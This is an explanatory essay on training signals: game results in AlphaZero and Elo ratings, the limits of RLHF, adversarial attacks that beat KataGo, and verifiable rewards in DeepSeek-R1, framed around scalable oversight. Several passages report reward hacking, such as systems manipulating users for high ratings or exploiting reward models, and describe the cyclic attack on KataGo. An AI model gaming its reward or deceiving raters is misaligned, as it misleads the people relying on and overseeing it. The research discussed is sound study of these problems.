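# Why game rewards produce superhuman play, why human feedback falls short of them, and what follows for scalable oversight

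## Where the training signal comes from

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by having it try actions and making the rewarded ones more likely. Using the result of a game as the reward, this method has produced programs that play better than any human, at backgammon in the 1990s and later, with AlphaZero, at chess and Go. Companies use the same method on the language models behind chatbots. A conversation has no final score, so the reward comes from people who compare answers and pick the one they prefer. People can only reward what they can recognise as good, and game results don't have this limit, which matters for training systems to do work that no person can check.

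### Rewards, copies and opponents

The part of a system that chooses what to do is its *policy*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions; a chess program's policy takes a position and returns a move. The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase, for example 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. Rewards may arrive at every step or only at the end, so RL adds them up, usually counting later ones for less, and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

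$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A game gives a reward only at the end, so the learner has to work out which moves deserve credit. Noughts and crosses is small enough to follow by hand. The program keeps a table that estimates the chance of winning from each position. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all others at 0.5. It then plays many games, usually choosing the move with the highest estimate but occasionally a random one, to see positions it would otherwise never reach. After each non-random move, it shifts the estimate for the earlier position a fraction of the way towards the estimate for the later one. If the fraction is a tenth, a position that led straight to a win goes from 0.5 to 0.55. When a later game reaches that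 position again, the estimate for the position before it goes from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, the results change the estimates for the opening positions too, without anyone having to explain to the program what a good opening looks like.

*Imitation learning* trains a system to copy what people did. A driving program, for example, learns when to turn the wheel from recordings of human drivers. Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) distinguishes this method from RL by what the human expert contributes. In RL the expert can score the system's behaviour, whereas in imitation learning the expert demonstrates the task and the system learns from the discrepancy between the demonstration and its own behaviour. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) likewise describes the main objective as replicating the expert's behaviour. Pure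 imitation learning therefore has nothing left to learn from once the system matches the expert, and it treats a move better than the expert's as an error.

*Self-play* is training in which a system plays against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also includes play against past versions, which is partly how AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go, was trained. The opponent improves as the player does, which keeps the games close enough to learn from. Self-play is harder to apply outside two-player games. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of attempts to do so, describes single-player versions in which a policy competes with an earlier version of itself. These versions still need something outside self-play to decide which of the two attempts was better, as the rules do in Go.

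### The Elo rating

To say how far a program has gone past human players, one needs a scale that does not depend on anybody's opinion of its moves. Chess players use the Elo rating, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. From the ratings of two players it predicts the *expected score* of each, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss nothing. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, writes the formula for player A against player B as

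$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The expected score depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. Equal players each expect 50%, and a player with a 100-point lead expects 64%. With a 400-point lead the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Draws count as half a point, so a player could score 91% over 100 games with 91 wins and 9 losses, or with 82 wins and 18 draws. A player who scores more than expected gains rating points in proportion to the surplus. Under the rules for top players, a favourite with a 400-point lead therefore gains less than one point by winning and loses about nine by losing.

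The predictions are approximate. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table with a slightly different curve, which puts the favourite at 92% for leads of 392 to 411 points. Milvang reports that actual results had drifted away from that table before FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024. A rating is also meaningful only within the pool of players who earned it, so the rating of a program that has played only other programs can't be compared directly with a grandmaster's. Within one pool, ratings have no upper limit, and a program's rating can keep rising as long as it keeps winning, whether or not any human understands why its moves are good.

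### Three sources of signal

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) begin by noting that training a system on a task requires some way to evaluate how well it is doing. They call the information from this evaluation the training signal and sort tasks by where it can come from.

For some tasks the training signal is *algorithmic*, meaning that a program computes it. Go is one example, because its rules determine who has won. Tasks for which a program can generate examples of correct behaviour are another. The program that scores a finished Go game needs no skill at Go, and it scores games between superhuman players as correctly as games between beginners.

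The paper notes that most useful tasks have no such program, and that in current practice people often provide the signal, which makes them the *human* source. They may demonstrate the task, by labelling an image or steering a robot by remote control, or they may judge what the system did. The paper's example is driving "well". A program can count collisions, but driving well also includes things like leaving a cyclist enough room, which a passenger notices at once but would struggle to write down as a formula.

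The remaining tasks are *beyond human* scale. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy, scientific progress and the security of a large computer network as examples. Their table pairs each of the three sources of training signal with both RL and supervised learning, which is training on examples that come with the right answer.

| | Algorithmic | Human | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
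| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018 they knew of no general method for the right-hand column. The transit system example in their appendix shows why. Suppose a city has two designs and wants to train a model to tell which is better. The model could learn to imitate human verdicts, but those may be far from the best possible. A good comparison would have to cover which routes and groups of passengers each design serves badly, its capacity at bottlenecks, how often it will break down, how much disruption construction will cause, and what upkeep will cost over the years. No single person can keep all of that in mind, so a human rater cannot reliably say which design is better.

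The other possibility is to build a railway, wait and measure the results. Christiano and colleagues put the delay for each new data point at ten years. In their own experiments with small problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples to master the puzzles. No programme of railway building could produce that many.

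After measurement, somebody would still have to decide how much reliability is worth in money, or what risk of failure a city should accept. The paper treats these as value judgements that a person makes whenever they combine the partial answers into a verdict. Scoring a game of Go requires no such judgement, because the rules define what counts as winning.

Some tasks belong partly in one column and partly in another. An engineer can simulate a transit network and get a number within an hour, which moves part of the task into the algorithmic column. How much that helps depends on how well the number reflects what the city wants.

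### Ratings, checks and proxies

The standard way to train on human judgement is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model. Developers first train it to imitate answers written by people. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two behaviours a person would prefer. Finally, they run RL with the reward model's score as the reward, which lets them train the policy on far more answers than people could read.

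In one of their examples, two language models were asked who is president of South Africa. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check for recent changes, and its answer was preferred. A rater can settle such a case with a quick search. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives much the same reason for the method, which is that many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact reward function. The formula that links scores to preferences is the Elo curve in different units, with two answers in place of two players and a person's opinion deciding the winner.

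A reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. It predicts what raters prefer, which may itself differ from what is good for them. Christiano and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Their example is user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may well go along with long-term benefit to society. But a system that maximises it with RL may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and *overoptimisation* is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means a better result. As a precaution, RLHF normally includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from.

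Developers do not need a reward model when a program can check the answer. A *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes, using, for example, a game's rules, a proof checker or a test suite. Training a language model on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs the tests. Lambert describes a trend since 2022 towards far more computing power at every stage of training, with a growing share going to RLVR. He names overoptimisation as the main difficulty of RLHF, and generalisation across tasks, or whether skill at checkable problems extends to others, as that of RLVR.

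Lambert's comparison also labels the verifiable reward "exact" and free of any proxy. That is right for the rules of Go but too generous for a test suite, which covers only the cases its author thought of. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, so the reward measures exactly whether the tests passed but is only a proxy for whether the software works.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising systems on the remaining tasks, which neither a program nor an unaided person can judge. Two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) show how the term's meaning has changed. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills, a problem that more human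 attention alone may not solve. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the training problem as how to supervise accurately when a task is too complex for people to understand and verify. The field is still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits*, from October 2026, reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

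### The question and four answers to it

What does the result of a game supply that a human rating does not, and can it be had where there is no game?

Some researchers hold that measured outcomes must replace ratings, because a system that learns from raters' approval cannot discover anything the raters would fail to appreciate. Others rely on people's ability to judge better than they perform, which lets a rater who could never do a backflip teach a system to do one. A third group expects unaided human judgement to become inadequate and wants to extend it with AI help. In *amplification*, a system is trained on the answers a person reaches with the help of several copies of it. In *debate*, two systems are trained to argue before a weaker judge. Still others see the choice of goal as the unsolved problem, since even a perfectly clear reward only makes a system good at whatever the reward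 measures.

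## How the result of a game took AlphaZero past human players

AlphaZero grew out of a series of Go programs that the London company DeepMind built from 2015 onwards. Chess programs had worked well using rules that programmers wrote for judging a position. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist had found such rules that worked for Go.

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it through self-play. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, and in March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started from random moves and the rules of Go, and after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero is a more general form of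 AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese game related to chess.

### How search improves on the network

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero's training as a loop. At its centre is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, go by the single letter θ. The network takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs:

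$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $p$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and $v$ is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. A $v$ of 1 means a certain win, and 0.3 means winning about 65 games in 100. Before training, the parameters are random, so neither output is useful.

AlphaGo Zero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first looks ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores one line of play at a time and returns most often to the moves that look best. For each move $a$ in position $s$, the search keeps the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of visits so far $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions it has reached through that move. Each new simulation starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest total of

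$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

until it comes to a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the value to the averages for every move on the way there. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high probability and few visits. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the size of the bonus, which shrinks as a move collects visits.

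In an invented position, three moves are worth considering. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1 and that the average values stay constant throughout the search.

| Move | Network's probability $p$ | Average value $Q$ | Visits after 16 simulations | Visits after 1,600 simulations | Search probability $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 10 | 400 | 0.250 |
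| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5 | 1,160 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1 | 40 | 0.025 |

After 16 simulations, the square root in the formula is 4. Move A's total is 0.25 + 0.60 × 4/11, or about 0.47. Move B's is 0.30 + 0.30 × 4/6, or 0.50, and move C's is 0.41. The next simulation goes to B because its total is highest, even though the network gave A twice B's probability. As the search continues, B keeps getting more visits because the positions after it are better. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to choose each move, and after that many, B has almost three times as many visits as A. Each move's share of the visits is its search probability, $\pi$.

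The search uses the same network that put A first, but it gives a better answer because it applies the network to positions further on in the game, where the consequences of A and B are easier to see, and averages over hundreds of them. If a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the exact score under the rules instead of the network's estimate. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because it takes the policy $p$ and returns a stronger policy $\pi$. (Amplification uses this step too, with a person and several AI assistants in place of the search.) In their tests, the finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

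### What the network learns from a finished game

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of a game in this way, with a new search for every move. For the first 30 moves it picks at random in proportion to the search probabilities, so that the games differ from one another, and after that it plays the most visited move. When the game is over, a program applies the rules and returns the result $z$, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. AlphaGo Zero stores every position of the game together with its $\pi$ and with $z$ from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

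$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the predicted result was from the real one. Suppose the network's $v$ for the invented position was 0.2. If the player to move won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and if that player lost, it is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. A single game is weak evidence about a position, but over millions of games $v$ moves towards the average result from similar positions.

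The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. For the invented position it is about 1.06, and it would fall to 0.67 if $p$ matched $\pi$ exactly. Training therefore raises the probability of B and lowers that of A, so the next search of a similar position starts from a better first guess. The last term penalises large parameters, which keeps the network from fitting particular games too closely.

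The result $z$ appears only in the first term, so it corrects the network's estimates of who is winning and affects its choice of moves only indirectly. Better estimates lead the next search to better moves, which the network then learns to predict. The loop repeats with the improved network.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. After three hours it played like a human beginner, capturing stones wherever it could, and by 19 hours its games showed the fundamentals of territory and influence. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred previously unknown variants. But it took much longer to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

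### Learning from human games instead

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using games from an online Go server. On a separate collection of professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves, while the self-play network predicted 49.0% and a larger self-play network predicted 51.3%. But when each network played with search, the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

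The self-play network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the table of errors is clear.) It was less accurate at predicting a professional's next move, but judging who is ahead matters more for winning.

The Elo ratings in the paper come from a tournament in which programs had five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues included results from AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human play, because ratings from self-play alone are unrealistically high. The AlphaGo Zero in this tournament is a larger version that trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

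| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The AlphaGo Master row is the most informative. Master used the same training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games and had some hand-made features that describe the board. Either difference might explain its lower rating. In a match with longer thinking time, it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, close to the 87% that the ratings predict. But Master had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. Starting from human moves did not limit it to the human level, because it went on to learn from results, which a program that only imitates does not do.

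None of these programs learned from human *ratings*, so the experiment doesn't show how well a Go program trained on them would play. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed such a program as a thought experiment.

Chess programs had also surpassed human players without learning from results. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 using an expert-designed evaluation of positions and a very fast search. Stockfish, a leading chess program, worked similarly when AlphaZero played it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. This 57% score corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points, though frequent draws compress the scale in chess. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, so AlphaZero's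 learned evaluation made up for a much smaller search. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo. The training loop was the same in each game, except that $z$ could also be 0 for a draw.

### What the result of a game supplies

Several properties of the training signal made this possible, and human raters lack them to different degrees.

A game's result is exact. AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version of Go scoring that a program can apply to any board, because the rules people normally use do not settle the score if a game stops while the borders of territory are still open. The formal rules determine the winner in the same way whoever is playing. Human raters, by contrast, can disagree with one another about the same answer, or with their own judgment from a week earlier. When two answers are both too difficult for them to evaluate,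 they may be unable to tell which is better.

Scoring the games also took almost no computation compared with playing them, for which AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors. A person who took one minute to work out who had won each of the 4.9 million games in the three-day run would need about 40 years of full-time work. RLHF makes scoring quick too, by using a reward model in place of the raters, but the scores then include the reward model's errors.

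The reward depends only on who wins, so a strange move earns as much credit as a conventional one if it leads to a win. This allowed AlphaGo Zero to abandon corner sequences that professionals had trusted. A teacher who graded every move would probably have marked the new moves down. People can judge outcomes too, such as whether a robot lands on its feet, but they usually have to rate advice or a business plan before there is an outcome to judge.

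Scoring only outcomes has the drawback that a game of a few hundred moves yields just one number. AlphaGo Zero made up for this with its search, which gives the network a target for every move. The search depends on knowing exactly what position each move will lead to. The rules of Go provide that, but nothing equivalent exists for, say, the effects of a new tax, so even a perfect measure of outcomes would be harder to learn from in such a domain.

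The scoring program's only input is the final board, so a player can raise the score only by getting a better board. A human rater reads the answer, so a confident tone or a well-hidden mistake can raise the rating without making the answer better. This difference matters more the longer training goes on, because RL reinforces whatever raises the reward.

In self-play, the opponent improves as the learner does, so the games stay close and a slightly better move can change who wins. A human rater's ability, though, stays roughly the same while the policy improves, until the policy's mistakes are too subtle for the rater to catch. Debate is an attempt to restore a well-matched opponent by treating an argument somewhat like a game of Go between two equal players.

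### Beating a superhuman program with weak play

An opponent that plays exactly as the learner does can also fail to expose the learner's weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much as AlphaZero does, and built a second program, an *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

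The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It marked out one corner of the board and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as players do when they have nothing left to gain. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and under Tromp-Taylor scoring KataGo got no points for territory with enemy stones still in it. Most human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won. KataGo had trained under these same rules, so passing was a mistake, but the example still shows that an exact scoring rule can differ from what people mean by winning.

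Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary learned what they call the cyclic attack, in which it builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo could often still rescue the ring, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it loses the stones. At 4,096 search visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on high-end home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

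The adversary plays bad Go, and human amateurs beat it. A Go expert who co-authored the research learned the attack from the game records and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. People have since used it against other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

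The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player one number, which puts all the players in a single order. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes from the attack that the word "superhuman" is a mistake. That seems too strong, because KataGo does beat people who try to win by playing good Go, which is what its rating measures. The rating does not predict how KataGo will do against somebody who has studied its weaknesses.

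Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo. The table gives results from both papers.

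| Version of KataGo | Defence | Search visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Attack positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More training of the same kind | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

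The rows don't compare the defences directly, because the amount of search and the effort put into each attack both vary. More search helps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The most worrying result in the table is therefore the adversary's 56% win rate against the May 2024 version, which used the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at only 64 visits.

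In a different kind of attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The adversary using this attack won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. A human player who has just heard about the cyclic attack can easily avoid it, but KataGo needed many examples and still lost to slightly different rings.

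For their other defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the original design was the problem. Cyclic attacks beat that program too. They now regard self-play as a likely cause, although they have not shown it directly. A program that plays only itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails on rings, which its opponent never builds. If so, the scoring did not cause the failure, because every result was correct and the training data simply lacked the games that would have exposed the mistake.

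A similar gap appears in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though it used only one training run for each defence. For Go, Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might be more robust than self-play but would need more computing power. They also think that much more training on attack positions could plausibly make KataGo take too much computing power to exploit eventually.

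## The view that measured outcomes must replace human ratings

KataGo lost to the cyclic attack even though every game result it trained on was correct. A Go program trained on human ratings would have the further problem of errors in its reward. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined such a program in August 2024 to explain what he thought was wrong with RLHF.

### A Go program trained on opinions

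The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes a thought experiment in which human raters choose which of two Go positions they prefer. About 100,000 such comparisons would train a reward model, and RL would then teach the program to reach positions that the reward model scores highly. The reward would not depend on who won the game.

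Karpathy predicted two failures. First, the raters' impressions could mislead the program, since a position may look good and still be lost. Second, and much worse in his view, the program would soon find bad positions that were unlike any the raters had compared and that the reward model happened to score highly.

Better raters would help only with the first failure. Even if professionals made all the comparisons, the reward model's scores would still be guesses for positions nobody had compared, and RL would steer the program toward positions whose scores are too high. AlphaGo Zero's estimates of who is winning are also a network's guesses, but when it plays toward a position it overrates, it tends to lose, and the result lowers the estimate. Karpathy's imaginary program gets a high reward for reaching such a position, and nothing in its training corrects that reward. Its developers could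 collect new comparisons to cover the positions it exploits, but Karpathy expected it to find others.

Karpathy thought that chatbots have the same problem. In a post quoted by Willison (2024), he described the reward model as "just a vibe check". It scores what raters tend to like, which may differ from what solves the user's problem. Developers also have to stop training early because the chatbot learns to exploit the reward model. In his example, a chatbot begins to answer many questions with "The the the the the", which the reward model for some reason rates as excellent.

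Karpathy still considered RLHF useful, partly because people find it easier to pick a good answer than to write one, but he complained that it could not do for language models what winning had done for AlphaGo. He wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale. He asked what the objective reward would be for summarising an article, telling a joke, answering a vague question about installing software or rewriting Java code in Python. The code rewrite is easier to score than the others, because a program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

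### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the argument to AI in general. They say that most ratings are *prejudgements*, because the rater decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. For example, an expert may approve a health assistant's advice without anyone checking whether the patient gets better. If the assistant suggested a treatment that works but looks wrong to the expert, it would get a low reward, and training would make it less likely to suggest that treatment again. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually limits how well a system can perform.

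Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which come from the effects of an action on the world. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a system that designs materials from simulated tensile strength. They also accept human judgement as a grounded reward, provided it comes after the action has had its effects. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, while an expert who reads the recipe can only predict whether it will be.

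A system that maximised one measurement would make a poor general assistant, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" sketches a way for users to choose among measurements. A neural network takes in the assistant's interactions with the user and the environment, and returns a single number as the reward. For a user who asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and these reports are used to adjust the network.

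Learning then happens at two levels. The assistant learns from frequent measurements, and the reward network learns from the user's rare reports. Suppose the network at first gives steps and sleep equal weight. The assistant learns to increase the reward by recommending long walks late at night, because the added steps raise it more than the lost sleep lowers it. After a month, the user reports being exhausted. Training on that report raises the network's weight on sleep, and the assistant has to find another plan. In this example, one report corrects a reward that had guided the assistant through a month of daily measurements. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a little human data could support a lot of autonomous learning.

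They also propose a substitute for the rules that let AlphaZero look ahead. The assistant could learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of its actions, such as how a user's sleep will change if it recommends joining a gym. It could then compare plans before trying them. Unlike the rules of Go, these predictions can be wrong, so the assistant would have to keep correcting them against what happens.

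### How a program's verdict trains a language model

RLVR is the part of this programme that developers have carried out at scale. The policy writes several answers to each question, a program grades each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The most common way to compare the answers comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It gives each answer an *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer did than the others in its group:

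$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times, with 408, 398, 418 and 388. Only 408 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58.

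| Right answers out of four | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

A right answer counts for more when the model usually gets the question wrong. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a version of the method that discards such groups, so training needs questions the model can sometimes solve.

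Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the new probability of answer $i$ divided by its old probability. The clip function limits how much one update can gain from a single answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a right answer more likely earns credit only until its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, and making a wrong answer less likely earns credit only down to 0.8 times.

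Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the others to the same question. The group's average serves the same purpose as AlphaZero's value estimate, which is to estimate how well the policy would normally do from that point, so developers don't have to train a second large network. But every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so if a model makes a mistake halfway through and still arrives at 408, training reinforces the mistake too.

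The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a learned reward model. DeepSeek found that an old reward model might not be good enough to supervise an improved policy, so it experimented with retraining the reward model as the policy changed. A program that checks final answers against known correct ones does not need to be updated in this way.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek applied the method on a much larger scale to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe applying RL to a language model that had learned only to predict text, without first training it on worked solutions. They suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

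The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked the final result or tested the code. In mathematics, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward depended only on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The model produced 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

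The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when Guo and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The two higher scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model also learned to write longer solutions and review them. It used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often, although it was not rewarded for using them.

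Guo and colleagues gave two reasons for not using a learned reward model on these problems. They had seen policies exploit such models during long RL runs, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing power and complicates the process. They give an example of this exploitation using a reward model for helpfulness. As training continued, the scores it gave rose while the policy's performance on programming problems fell, which is close to what Karpathy had described.

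But DeepSeek still needed reward models. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, so DeepSeek started again from the same text-trained model and alternated between training it by imitation and by RL. The table shows scores at each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model compares answers to everyday requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
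|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on checkable problems | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | RL, mainly on checkable problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Imitation of about 800,000 selected answers | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | RL with program checks and reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Training on checkable problems made R1-Zero good at mathematics but left it with the lowest AlpacaEval score in the table. The largest improvement on everyday requests came in the final stage, which included the reward models. Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

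Some of the final gain on AlpacaEval may come from one AI judge agreeing with another, because the helpfulness reward model was trained on the preferences of another DeepSeek model. But R1 also did well in human votes. A week after its release, it shared first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

R1-Zero also resembles AlphaGo Zero less than its name suggests. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, whereas R1-Zero began with a model trained on 14.8 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of words, including a lot of mathematics and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that such a model already has considerable potential for reasoning, which RL brings out.

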